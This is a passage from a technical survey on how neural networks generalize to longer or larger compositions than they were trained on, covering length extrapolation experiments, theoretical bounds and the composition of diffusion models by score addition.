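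The researchers compared this baseline with language models that kept a running sum. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number, and each turn named one word whose number the model had to add. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the best one fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 0.99 accuracy on each turn would take 69. When the researchers edited the conversation so that all earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, and it was lower again when they inserted mistakes.

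The formula can underestimate accuracy on a sum modulo 5, because a later mistake can cancel an earlier one. If mistakes are random, a model with an accuracy of 0.99 per step gives the right final remainder 26 per cent of the time after 200 steps, where the formula predicts 13 per cent. Mistakes may also come in clusters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model, not "an empirically confirmed law", and describes a pattern in which runs either go well or fail completely. The accuracy of 0.30 at 20 steps could also arise if 37 per cent of runs had an accuracy of 0.99 per step and the rest always failed. Recording the accuracy at each step helps distinguish these cases.

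### A control model trained on the larger size

Longer problems can be harder per step even for a model that has trained on them, so a result below the compounding baseline does not prove that the model did worse because the problems were outside its training range. For this reason, Hupkes and colleagues compared their networks with copies trained on all sizes. The comparison is cleanest if the experimenter tests both models on the same examples.

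Yu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model with reinforcement learning on questions of depth 2, 4 and 6, and another copy on depths 2, 4, 6 and 8. At depth 8, the first copy failed on 71.9 per cent of questions and the second on 36.0 per cent. The difference of about 36 points is an estimate of how much never training at that depth raises the failure rate. The other 36 points are failures that remain even with such training. The estimate is rough because there were few test questions and because the second copy, which had more data, trained for longer.

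As with the Countdown puzzles, problems of equal depth can differ in difficulty. At depth 4, one model failed on 38.5 per cent of one type of question and 92.9 per cent of another. If the mix of types changes with depth, a graph of failures against depth will partly reflect that change.

### A simple rule as a baseline

A model may also do well on a test that a much simpler method passes. In some experiments, biologists increase the activity of one or two genes in a cell and measure how the activity of all the others changes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether seven deep-learning models could predict the result for a pair of genes. The models trained on the results for 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and the test used another 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this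 with five random splits of the pairs.

Their simple rule adds the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B = result for A + result for B − result with no change

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 2 in untreated cells, 3 after changing A and 2.5 after changing B, the additive rule predicts 3.5 after changing both. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error. The rule cannot predict interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum of the separate effects, but the models were no better at finding these than a rule that always predicts no change. Only about 4 per cent of the measurements showed a clear interaction, which helps to explain why adding works so well.

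Later studies partly agree. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that many other benchmarks found the same, but that the large models do better on the measures used in some newer ones. It describes the question as open.

This is mainly a test of new combinations, since the deep-learning models had already trained on 62 other pairs. It would test extrapolation if they had trained only on single genes, as the additive rule does. The same check applies to longer compositions. If adding the separate effects of the parts already gives the right answer for three or four parts, a model's success does not show that it has learned how the parts interact.

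### The end-of-sequence problem

A language model usually ends its output by producing a special end token. A model trained only on short answers may produce this token too early, even if its output up to that point is correct.

*Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) tested a recurrent network that applies a chain of lookup tables to a three-digit binary string and writes out each result. Training used chains of one to four tables. With the kind of attention used in transformers, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0 when the input was three tokens longer than in training. A new kind of attention did better. Its answers were often too short, but everything the network wrote before the end token was correct. Scoring only the output before the end token is lenient, since a network that stops after one correct result also gets full marks.

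A stricter method is to supply the correct length. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) prevented the model from producing the end token and cut its output at the right place, which they call an oracle evaluation. They also trained models without any end token. In one task, networks had to close nested brackets in sequences ten times longer than those in training. In one setting, networks trained without an end token scored 0.98 and those trained with one scored 0.68. The task did not require either to stop, so learning to predict the end had also damaged the content. The internal states of the networks trained with an end token tracked the position in the sequence and broke down beyond the trained lengths.

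In the length test on SCAN, a dataset that pairs commands with sequences of actions, models are trained on outputs up to a certain length and tested on longer ones. Csordás and colleagues later showed that much of the failure in transformers came from how they represent positions. The original design numbers positions from the start of the sequence, while a relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens. The table gives the median exact-match accuracy over five runs for two of the training length limits.

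| Transformer | Trained on up to 22 tokens | Trained on up to 26 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, chooses when to stop (Newman and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| Same model, correct length supplied | 53% | 76% |
| Trained without an end token, correct length supplied | 58% | 82% |
| Relative positions, chooses when to stop (Csordás and colleagues) | 20% | 61% |
| Relative positions and the same weights in every layer, chooses when to stop | 20% | 100% |

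The two studies used different settings, so small differences between their results mean little. With the limit at 22, about 80 per cent of the test commands used a pattern that never occurred in training, such as "walk around left thrice", so the low scores in the first column reflect new combinations as well as length. The end token matters less in some tasks. Removing it made no consistent difference when Newman and colleagues trained models to translate German into English, possibly because sentences contain other clues to their length.

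Researchers have since found other ways to decide when to stop. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same block of layers repeatedly, more times for longer problems. The number of repetitions can come from a known rule, or the program can run up to a maximum and choose the step where the model is most confident. On addition and copying, these models were almost perfect at lengths ten greater than the longest in training, where ordinary next-token models failed. In Papazov and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, stopping is one of five moves, along with left, right, up and down. The controller sees one cell at a time and learns from complete traces of a correct procedure, so it has examples of when to stop as well as what to write. This takes more than questions and answers, because someone must already have a procedure that solves the task.

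## Why success inside the training range does not predict success beyond it

Two models can have the same score on every interpolation test and very different scores on longer compositions. The usual explanation is underdetermination, meaning that a training set of short examples leaves several rules open:

1. Many rules give the right output for every composition in the training range.
2. Some of those rules give different outputs for larger compositions.
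3. Training settles on one rule, and the choice depends on the model's architecture, on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and on chance.
4. Two models can therefore agree inside the training range and disagree beyond it.

Bradley's two rules for drawing objects, one of which stops after three, fit this pattern, and so does a language model that computes correctly but ends its answer at a length familiar from training. The argument shows only that a model can succeed inside the training range and fail beyond it. Interpolation tests would still predict performance on longer compositions well if nearly all the rules that fit short examples also agreed on long ones, or if training reliably picked the correct rule.

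### Rules that fit every short example

In one task from *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, the model reads a string of letters from a 15-letter alphabet and answers yes if all 15 letters occur and no otherwise. No string of 14 letters or fewer can contain all 15, so a model that always answers no gets a perfect score on such strings, however many are tested. Strings of exactly 15 letters can expose the mistake, but only about three in a million random ones contain every letter. About 60 per cent of random 50-letter strings do.

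The threshold length for fixed-precision transformers, here called C, applies to a model that is right on every string up to that length. Real training sets contain only a sample of the possible strings, so the paper also works out how many are enough. Think of a string as passing through up to C stages before it reveals everything about the two models. With s different letters chosen at random, each new letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving the string on to the next stage. The number of training strings of length K that guarantees a given error rate is then proportional to

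1 / P(at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s)

The table applies this formula to two letters and a threshold of 10. The middle column is the number of strings divided by the smallest number that could be enough, and the last column multiplies this ratio by the length.

| Training length K | Strings needed | Total symbols needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 12 | 52 | 622 |
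| 15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 31 |

Increasing string length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed about 600-fold and the total amount of text about 300-fold. A few long strings can therefore be more useful than many short ones. Beyond about 25 symbols, the drawbacks of making strings longer outweigh the benefits.

These figures are guarantees, and a real model may need fewer examples. The researchers therefore also trained ordinary transformers on the alphabet task and two others, kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy, and tested them on strings five times longer. Accuracy on the long strings still depended heavily on the length and number of training strings. With the same total amount of text, training on fewer, longer strings often gave better results.

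The theory also gives conditions under which a good score inside the training range does predict a good score beyond it. If the training strings are long enough, and the learned model differs from the correct one on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to that length, then it differs on a fraction less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. However, the known bounds on C are too large to be useful in practice, and the theory leaves out position encodings, the signals that give a transformer the order of its tokens.

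Yang and colleagues studied the same question without the limit on precision. They take every pair of rules whose descriptions have at most c symbols and find the shortest string on which the two rules differ. A learner needs training strings up to the length of the longest of these, which can be far longer than the descriptions. For example, the rule "at most 1,000 a's" agrees with "any number of a's" on every string of up to 1,000 symbols, but the number 1,000 takes only ten binary digits to write.

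Their proof that no algorithm can compute the necessary length uses polynomial equations. For any such equation, they construct a rule that accepts only strings that encode a whole-number solution. If the equation has no such solution, the rule rejects every string. If it has one, the rule may still match one that rejects everything until the strings are long enough to encode the solution. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a whole-number solution, so none can compute how long the strings must be to tell the two rules apart.

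This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary tasks may need much less. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition and could not add 20-digit numbers. But training on 30-digit addition was enough for them to add 60-digit numbers. Past a certain point, adding more examples made little difference, as one would expect if the length of the examples mattered more than their number.

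### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Ebrahimi and colleagues examined which kind of rule different networks learn for sums modulo m. They looked for the smallest training set from which a network learns the task, trying up to 20 sizes for each combination of network, list length and modulus. At each size they trained with three learning rates and five random seeds, and they counted the size as sufficient if any of the 15 runs succeeded. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

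The main comparison was between a six-layer transformer and two recurrent networks. A transformer can look back at the whole list whenever it produces an output, while a recurrent network has to update its memory as each number arrives, which pushes it towards keeping a running remainder. The recurrent networks were an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which multiplies its memory by a matrix that depends on the current number.

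The task's three answer formats supervise the networks in different ways. The next table shows rescaled accuracy (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for each format on lists of 20 numbers modulo 5, after training on lists of 2 to 10 numbers.

| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Remainders written after the list | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
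| Remainder given with each number | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle row is the clearest case of success inside the training range without success beyond it. All three networks learned to write out the remainders for new lists of up to ten numbers. The transformer needed the fewest examples, about 1,100, while the state-space model needed 19,500 and the LSTM 28,400. At 20 numbers, all three were at chance. The recurrent networks probably failed because they had to hold the whole list in a fixed-size memory before writing anything. In the top row, the transformer failed differently, because it did not learn to give the final answer even for new lists of up to ten numbers.

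To test whether a network uses one solution for all lengths, the researchers computed a sharing factor. This is the sum of the smallest training sets needed to learn each length separately, divided by the smallest training set needed to learn all the lengths together. A factor above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. The transformer that wrote out its remainders had a factor of 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took more than three times as many examples as training a separate network for each. It needed about 30 lists when every list had exactly ten numbers. With the other two kinds of supervision, the transformer's factor was around 1 or lower, while the recurrent networks had factors far above 1. When the recurrent networks wrote the remainders after the list, their factor was about 1.

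Another experiment filled the training set with the shortest lists first and added longer ones only when the shorter ones ran out. For parity there are 1,020 lists of two to nine digits, and about 820 are left for training after some are set aside for validation. The transformer that wrote out its remainders needed 824 lists to succeed at all lengths up to ten, so it apparently had to see a few of length ten. The dense state-space model, given a remainder with each digit, needed four lists. For sums modulo 50 it needed about 2,500 lists, whether the longest had 5 numbers or 30. That equals 50 × 50, or one example for each pair of running remainder and next number.

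The network succeeded at twice the training length in the same cases where its sharing factor was high. Sharing is useful to measure because it requires no long examples, but this evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks and kinds of supervision. The transformer follows the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it does not reach. That alone could explain the transformer's failure on longer lists, but not its low sharing factor, which the researchers measured entirely inside the training range. They found the same pattern of sharing for chains of permutations, where the order of the steps affects the result.

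### Shortcuts in chains of operations

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, compared two transformers that differ mainly in whether their layers share weights. BERT has different weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. The task gives the model a starting state and a chain of instructions, presented in shuffled order. Each instruction either keeps or flips the previous state in the chain, and the model has to give the state after each one, which amounts to tracking parity.

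BERT and ALBERT were both trained on chains of four and reached 100 per cent accuracy at that length. On the fifth and sixth steps of longer chains, BERT scored about 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, while ALBERT did much better. This may be because ALBERT worked through the chains one step per layer and BERT did not. A BERT with only two layers could learn chains of four, which is too few layers for that method. ALBERT needed at least four layers for chains of four, and at least six to be nearly perfect on the fifth step.

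Redman and colleagues also examined the models' attention patterns. In ALBERT, each instruction attended mostly to the one before it, as a step-by-step procedure would require. In BERT's later layers, all the outputs attended to a single token in the first instruction, which they interpret as a shortcut. They did not test whether changing the attention patterns changed the answers, so the evidence for these two procedures is indirect.

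ALBERT has fewer weights to learn, which alone might explain its simpler solution. An earlier experiment on the same kind of task tested this by shrinking BERT to roughly the same number of weights. The smaller BERT failed even on the chain length it had trained on, so ALBERT's solution is more likely simpler because it reuses the same layer. For images, the corresponding property may be how much each part of a picture depends on distant parts.

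### The part played by chance

A network's architecture does not determine which rule it learns, because copies of the same network can also learn different rules. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018) gave an early demonstration in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*. They trained a small LSTM to replace each input symbol with three symbols from a set reserved for it. The training data had 100,000 inputs of 5 to 10 symbols, with no symbol repeated within an input. They trained the network 50 times with identical settings and different random seeds.

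| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of input as in training | 99.73% | 99.85% | 99.88% |
| Inputs with repeated symbols | 45.70% | 86.67% | 99.85% |
| Shorter inputs, 1–4 symbols | 32.80% | 64.36% | 96.35% |
| Longer inputs, 11–15 symbols | 0.15% | 32.09% | 97.60% |

The run with the best score on longer inputs had the worst score on repeated symbols. Across the 50 runs, the two scores had a correlation of −0.71, so the seeds did not simply produce networks that were better or worse overall. Weber and colleagues had chosen the learning rate and dropout using unusual inputs of 3 to 12 symbols, but the scores still varied between runs.

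Six years later, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found the same thing in a much more capable model. Their transformer had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million additions of numbers with up to 40 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse, so the model could work from the units upwards, and marked digits of the same place value with the same label. The best run was more than 98 per cent accurate on 100-digit numbers.

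Zhou and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy up to 40 digits. On longer numbers, their accuracy varied widely, and two got almost every answer wrong at 100 digits. In the other eight, more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Accuracy on long numbers also fluctuated during training. The researchers then combined three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data. The ordering made a large difference even when the initial weights were the same, although some initial weights did well with nearly any ordering.

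### Longer training and dropout

Ordinary overfitting lowers a model's score on new examples of a familiar size. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, describe a kind that appears only at greater lengths. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens, then scored them on RULER, a set of tests that require a model to find and use information in long texts. With weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the models extrapolated best after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without it, the peak score was 55 per cent higher and came at 44,000 steps, but the score fell to almost half of that peak by the end of training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* had already reported such a decline for recurrent networks.

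Dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training, reduced the decline, but its position in the network was crucial. Most implementations apply it just before normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. Dropout scales up the surviving values to compensate for the missing ones, which makes the vector larger on average, and normalization then shrinks all its values. There is no dropout at test time, so the next layer receives larger average values than it did in training. If dropout removes 30 per cent of the values, and the part it acts on accounts for half of the vector's squared size, the averages are about 9 per cent smaller in training than at test time. Applying dropout after normalization removes this mismatch, and a further correction by Vasylenko and colleagues also keeps the variance nearly the same.

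They tested these versions on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that had trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. They limited some of its attention layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens and continued training at the same length. The scores are from RULER:

| Continued training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout or weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
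| Dropout before normalization | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| Same, with variance correction | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

The version that scores best inside the training range scores worst at every greater length. An experimenter choosing among the four by their results at 4,000 tokens would pick the only one that fails almost completely at 8,000. On a simpler test, which hides one fact in a long text, the model with dropout after normalization was still right every time at 256,000 tokens, 64 times the training length, while the models without dropout scored zero at twice the training length.

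Zhou and colleagues found that dropout made addition of longer numbers much worse, so they left it out of their models. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute that result to the usual placement of dropout. This is plausible, but the tests in the table measure how well a model uses longer texts, which is a different problem from carrying out more steps of arithmetic. Dropout also helped Mamba2, a recurrent design, copy longer strings. At one test length beyond the training range, Mamba2 copied 69 per cent of strings perfectly with the corrected dropout, compared with 33 per cent with weight decay.

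### Longer examples of a related task

The other tasks in the training data can also change which rule a model learns. *Extrapolation by Association* describes transformers that trained on additions of up to 16 digits and failed on longer ones. Another model trained on additions of up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks at up to 32 digits. The simpler tasks were adding each pair of digits without carrying and marking where a carry occurs. This model could often add numbers of up to 32 digits.

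Seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself. Addition did not improve beyond 16 digits when the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers, which takes the same input but needs no arithmetic. Training on string copying and string reversal together did not help either task. Depth-first search through a maze and finding the shortest path did help each other, whichever of the two had the longer examples. In arithmetic, the effect was strongest when the longest examples of the related tasks were between half and twice as long as those of the main task.

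Examples of carrying at 32 digits do not logically rule out any rule for addition, because a model could keep the two tasks entirely separate. They help only if the model uses some of the same components for both. The researchers found that models with better transfer also used more of the same attention heads, the units that look up earlier tokens, for the two tasks. But transfer varied among five models trained on identical data with different random seeds, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell during training.

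### Does a preference for simple rules solve the problem?

If training tends to produce simple rules, and the correct rule is the simplest one that fits the data, then short examples could be enough for a model to handle longer compositions. For instance, "draw an object at every marked position" is simpler than the same rule with a limit of three objects.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives this idea some support by analysing Guess & Check, a hypothetical learner that draws random network weights until the network fits all the training examples. Simple rules come up more often because a small network that computes the rule can sit inside a larger one in many ways. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on the complexity of the rule. For a learner that may choose any network that fits, the main term in the bound grows with the square of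 the network's width. For Guess & Check, it grows with the network's width multiplied by the width the rule requires. If the network has width 256 and the rule requires width 8, the two products are 65,536 and 2,048. In the experiments with real training, network size made little difference, and task complexity mattered more.

The simplest rule that fits the training data can be the wrong one. If the task is to check whether a string contains all 15 letters, "always no" is correct for every string of up to 14 letters and simpler than checking, so a preference for simplicity makes that mistake more likely. Simplicity also depends on which operations a network can perform easily. Updating a remainder is a natural step for a recurrent network, while the transformers studied by Ebrahimi and colleagues more easily learned separate solutions for separate lengths. Guess & Check also has no training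 process, so it cannot account for models that lose the ability to extrapolate as training continues.

The RASP-L conjecture, which Yang and colleagues describe, is an attempt to define what is simple for a transformer. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out directly. The 2024 conjecture is that transformers extrapolate to longer inputs on a task if and only if the task has a short RASP-L program. Other researchers later proved a version for a related language, C-RASP, whose programs work by counting symbols up to the current position. The proof assumes an ideal learner that always selects the simplest transformer that fits every string up to some length. It shows that this learner extrapolates to longer inputs once that length is great enough, but not how great it must be.

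Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, checked C-RASP and six other theories against experiments. They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes, nine ways of encoding positions and five seeds, for 135 runs per task. A task counted as a success if at least one trained model had a rescaled accuracy above 90 per cent at every size up to 256.

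C-RASP made the most correct predictions, 13 out of 16 tasks, while the others made between 5 and 10. However, on eight of those 13 tasks, a transformer trained directly on the larger sizes also failed at the largest. C-RASP correctly predicted that these eight tasks are hard, but this is little evidence about extrapolation. Parity is an extreme case because, in one setting with inputs of eight digits, the five runs scored between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent on their own training examples, so there was nothing to extrapolate. Of the 16 tasks, C-RASP was right about five of the eight that remain.

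Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were for tasks with brackets nested at most four deep. C-RASP can express a rule for these tasks, so it predicts that transformers will extrapolate. Transformers learned the tasks at every input size they trained on, but none extrapolated from 32 to 256. The third wrong prediction was for a task in which the model finds the previous occurrence of a symbol and returns whatever followed it. C-RASP can only count, so it predicts that transformers will not extrapolate, but they did in 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.

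None of the position encodings worked for every task. Altabaa and colleagues found that an encoding built from sine waves extrapolated when the model had to fetch an item by its number in a list, as long as the numbers stayed within a fixed range. Encodings based on the distance between tokens worked for finding a previous occurrence of a token. For one kind of bracket nested to any depth, only models with no position encoding succeeded, and only with one of the five seeds in one of the 27 combinations. This task can be solved by counting opening and closing brackets, which does not require exact positions. Zhou and colleagues found that models with no position encoding fell behind on addition beyond about 60 digits, while a distance-based encoding called FIRE, trained with randomly spaced position numbers, stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits.

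The test by Altabaa and colleagues required only one of 135 runs to succeed, so a success shows that training can find a rule that extrapolates, but not that it usually does.

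## Adding up diffusion models trained on single concepts

A network that trains on small compositions may or may not find a rule that also works for larger ones. Another approach leaves the combining to a fixed formula. A developer trains diffusion models on one concept each, such as an object in a particular place, and adds up their scores during generation. For k concepts the combined score is

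s_b + (s₁ − s_b) + (s₂ − s_b) + … + (s_k − s_b)

Here s₁ is the score of the model for concept 1, and s_b is the score of a background model, such as one trained on empty scenes. The models can be separate networks or one network with different conditions. Each score covers the whole image, so much of s₁ concerns the floor and the lighting, which are the same in every scene. Subtracting s_b leaves the changes that put an object in place 1. At each denoising step, the program adds these changes for all concepts and moves the noisy image in the resulting direction.

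Since scores are gradients of log-densities, adding and subtracting them corresponds to multiplying and dividing densities. At zero noise, the combined score belongs to a density proportional to

p_b · (p₁/p_b) · (p₂/p_b) ⋯ (p_k/p_b)

Adding up diffusion models trained on single concepts uses the same additive rule as for pairs of genes, but applies it to log-densities. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) examines when this gives the right images, and whether models of single objects can produce scenes with several objects.

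### Why some formulas exclude two objects

Suppose p₁ generates scenes with one object in the lower left corner, p₂ generates scenes with one object in the upper right, and the goal is a scene with both. The simplest formula is the product p₁ · p₂, which means adding the two scores without subtracting a background score. Neither model generates scenes with two objects, so the product is zero for every correct image.

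Another formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let c₁ be the event that an image has an object in the lower left, and c₂ the event that it has one in the upper right. The image settles whether each event has occurred, so the two are independent given the image, and

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₁) · p(x | c₂) / p(x)

The background here is p(x), the distribution of all training images. Much earlier work on composing diffusion models used this version, which Bradley and colleagues call the Bayes composition. But if every training image has one object, c₁ and c₂ never occur together, so the left side of the equation is undefined. On the right side, p(x | c₁) and p(x | c₂) are both zero for every two-object image. The derivation therefore holds only for combinations that the training distribution already contains.

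The formula with an empty background seems to have the same problem, since a two-object image gives 0 × 0 ÷ 0. However, the sampler works with noisy densities, which are positive everywhere, and these give the expression a value. A toy example based on one from Bradley and colleagues shows the difference. An "image" has two places, where 1 means an object and 0 means none. Model 1 always produces (1, 0), model 2 always produces (0, 1), and the right combination is (1, 1). After adding Gaussian noise to every distribution, one can work out where each combined density is highest:

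| Formula | Background | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ · p₂ | none | (0.5, 0.5) |
| p₁ · p₂ / p_u | unconditional: (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often | (0.5, 0.5) |
| p₁ · p₂ / p_b | empty: always (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The unconditional background fails because it sometimes has an object in place 2, while model 1 always leaves that place empty. The difference between their scores therefore includes a push to clear place 2, which works against model 2. With the empty background, both leave place 2 empty, so the difference there is zero. The problem with the unconditional background gets worse with more places. If the user requests an object in all n places, the Bayes composition is most likely to return 1/n in each. For nine places that is 0.11, closer to an empty scene than a full one.

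### Projective composition and factorized conditionals

Judging a formula requires a definition of the right result. Bradley and colleagues propose one called projective composition. For each model pᵢ, the user chooses a function Πᵢ that extracts the aspect of the image to preserve. A distribution is a projective composition if, for every i, Πᵢ(x) has the same distribution when x is drawn from the composition as when x is drawn from pᵢ. In the example with two corners, Π₁ keeps the pixels around the lower left corner and Π₂ those around the upper right. For an oil painting of a particular dog, one function would extract the content and the other the style.

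The definition allows images that no single model can generate. It doesn't specify how the preserved aspects relate to one another, so several distributions can satisfy it. Sometimes no distribution can, for instance when two models require different colours for the same pixels.

Score addition provably gives a projective composition if the models are factorized conditionals. This means that one can divide the pixels into separate groups M_b, M₁, …, M_k so that

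pᵢ(x) = pᵢ(pixels in Mᵢ) · p_b(all other pixels)

and the groups are independent of one another under p_b. In other words, model i behaves as if it drew a background image and then repainted only the pixels in Mᵢ, without regard to the rest.

The proof starts by dividing pᵢ by p_b. The pixels outside Mᵢ cancel, which leaves pᵢ(Mᵢ)/p_b(Mᵢ). Multiplying p_b by all k of these ratios replaces the background's content in each group with that of the corresponding model:

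p_b(M_b) · p₁(M₁) · p₂(M₂) ⋯ p_k(M_k)

The diffusion process adds independent noise to every pixel, so the noisy distributions keep the structure of the clean ones and the same cancellation works at every noise level. The summed score is then exactly the score of the noisy combination, so the ordinary sampler draws from the right distribution. Summing the scores does not require knowing where the groups are, because the formula does not involve them.

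The groups can also be colour channels. In one experiment, each condition specified objects of one colour on a grey background. Yellow differs from the grey mainly in the blue channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects have about as much blue as the background, so their groups do not overlap with yellow's. As the theorem predicts, score addition combined yellow objects with blue, cyan and magenta ones. It failed to combine yellow objects with brown, grey, green or red ones.

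The theory also covers models that become factorized conditionals only after a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Their combined density is still a projective composition at zero noise, and the user does not need to know the transformation. But the sampler may not reach this density, because noise that is independent in one set of coordinates is generally not independent in another. All the pairs of colours should combine in this weaker sense, yet more sophisticated samplers also failed on the difficult pairs. One possible reason is that the combined distribution can change abruptly as the noise decreases, even when each model's distribution changes smoothly.

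### Nine objects from models of one

Bradley and colleagues tried to combine up to nine positions in CLEVR scenes, in three settings:

| Setting | Training images for each position | Background images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty background | one object, at that position | no objects | works for several objects, then deteriorates |
| Unconditional background | one object, at that position | one object, at a random position | fails, often with no objects at all |
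| Cluttered scenes | an object at that position and 0–4 others | 1–5 objects at random positions | works beyond five, with visible faults at large numbers |

The top two rows use the same position models, so the difference in background must explain why one works and the other does not. With the empty background, the models are close to factorized conditionals, because each position's images match the empty scene everywhere except around the object. The match is not exact, since objects cast shadows and can hide one another. Bradley and colleagues attribute the deterioration in crowded scenes to these interactions.

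The cluttered setting uses the Bayes composition, which failed with single objects. It works here because the unconditional images already contain many objects in random places, so requiring an object in one place changes little elsewhere. In a simplified version, the background fills each of n places independently with probability q, and model i does the same but always fills place i. The average of all the models is the unconditional distribution, and its mean squared relative difference from the background is (1 − q)/(nq). For q = 0.3, this is 0.26 with nine places and 0.02 with a hundred.

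The real training images had between one and five objects, so the places were not fully independent. But if each of the nine places were filled independently with probability 0.3, only 2 to 3 per cent of scenes would have more than five objects, so the cut-off at five makes little difference. The trained unconditional model also sometimes drew six objects.

Generating nine objects is an extrapolation by a factor of 9 in the empty-background setting, where training scenes had one object, but only 1.8 in the cluttered setting, where they had up to five. The evidence consists of sample images without success rates, so it does not establish the largest number of objects that can be composed reliably.

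Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction*, applied the same rule to a generator that fills in an image's discrete tokens over several rounds, adding differences of log-probabilities instead of differences of scores. The background was the generator's own prediction without a condition, and the CLEVR training images contained up to five objects, so this resembles the cluttered setting. They show scenes made from six, seven and eight requested positions, but report error rates only for one to three. Those rates are much lower than those of earlier methods, but they do not measure success on scenes with more objects than those in training.

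### Sampling error and Feynman–Kac correction

Without factorized conditionals, following the summed score usually gives the wrong distribution even if every model's score is exact. The noisy scores add up to something other than the score of the noisy combination. Soiffer and colleagues work this out for Gaussians centred on zero. Take a background with variance 1.1 and two concepts with variances 10 and 1. The exact combination has variance

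1 / (1/10 + 1/1 − 1/1.1) = 5.24

A sampler that follows the summed score without adding new noise ends with variance 10 × 1 / 1.1 = 9.09. If the background variance is 1, the same as that of one of the concepts, both calculations give 10 and the error disappears.

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, correct this error by generating K candidates, called particles, at the same time. Each particle follows the summed score and carries a weight that records how far this procedure is drifting from the intended distribution. The program repeatedly resamples the particles, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low ones, and finally returns one of them. For two concepts, the logarithm of a particle's weight changes at the rate

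σ² · (s₁ − s_b) · (s₂ − s_b)

where σ is the strength of the added noise and the dot between the brackets is the dot product of the two vectors. A constant, the same for every particle, makes no difference. In the Gaussian example, the differences point in opposite directions, and more strongly so at points far from the centre. Those particles lose weight, and the spread shrinks from 9.09 towards 5.24.

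With factorized conditionals, the two differences affect separate pixels, so their dot product is zero. All the weights therefore stay equal, and there is nothing to correct. But the derivation by Skreta and colleagues assumes exact scores, and a trained network only approximates them.

### Errors in the learned scores

By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most the sampling error plus the error from inaccurate scores. To separate the two errors, Soiffer and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional Gaussians and ran the same sampler with the network's scores and with the exact scores. One concept had variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other had the reverse. With a background variance of 10 in both directions, the target has variance 1 and lies where there are many training points. With a background variance of 1, the target has variance 10 and extends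 into corners that the training data rarely reach. About 12 per cent of this target's points have both coordinates more than three units from zero, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 points from either concept.

Both of these cases are factorized conditionals, but background variances of 20 and 1.1 give similar targets that are not. The table shows the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance from the target, averaged over 30 training runs with 10,000 training points. A generator that returned variance 1 instead of 10 would have a distance of 2.16.

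| Case | Learned scores, no correction | Learned, 256 particles | Exact scores, no correction | Exact, 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized, well covered | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Factorized, sparse data | 0.395 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
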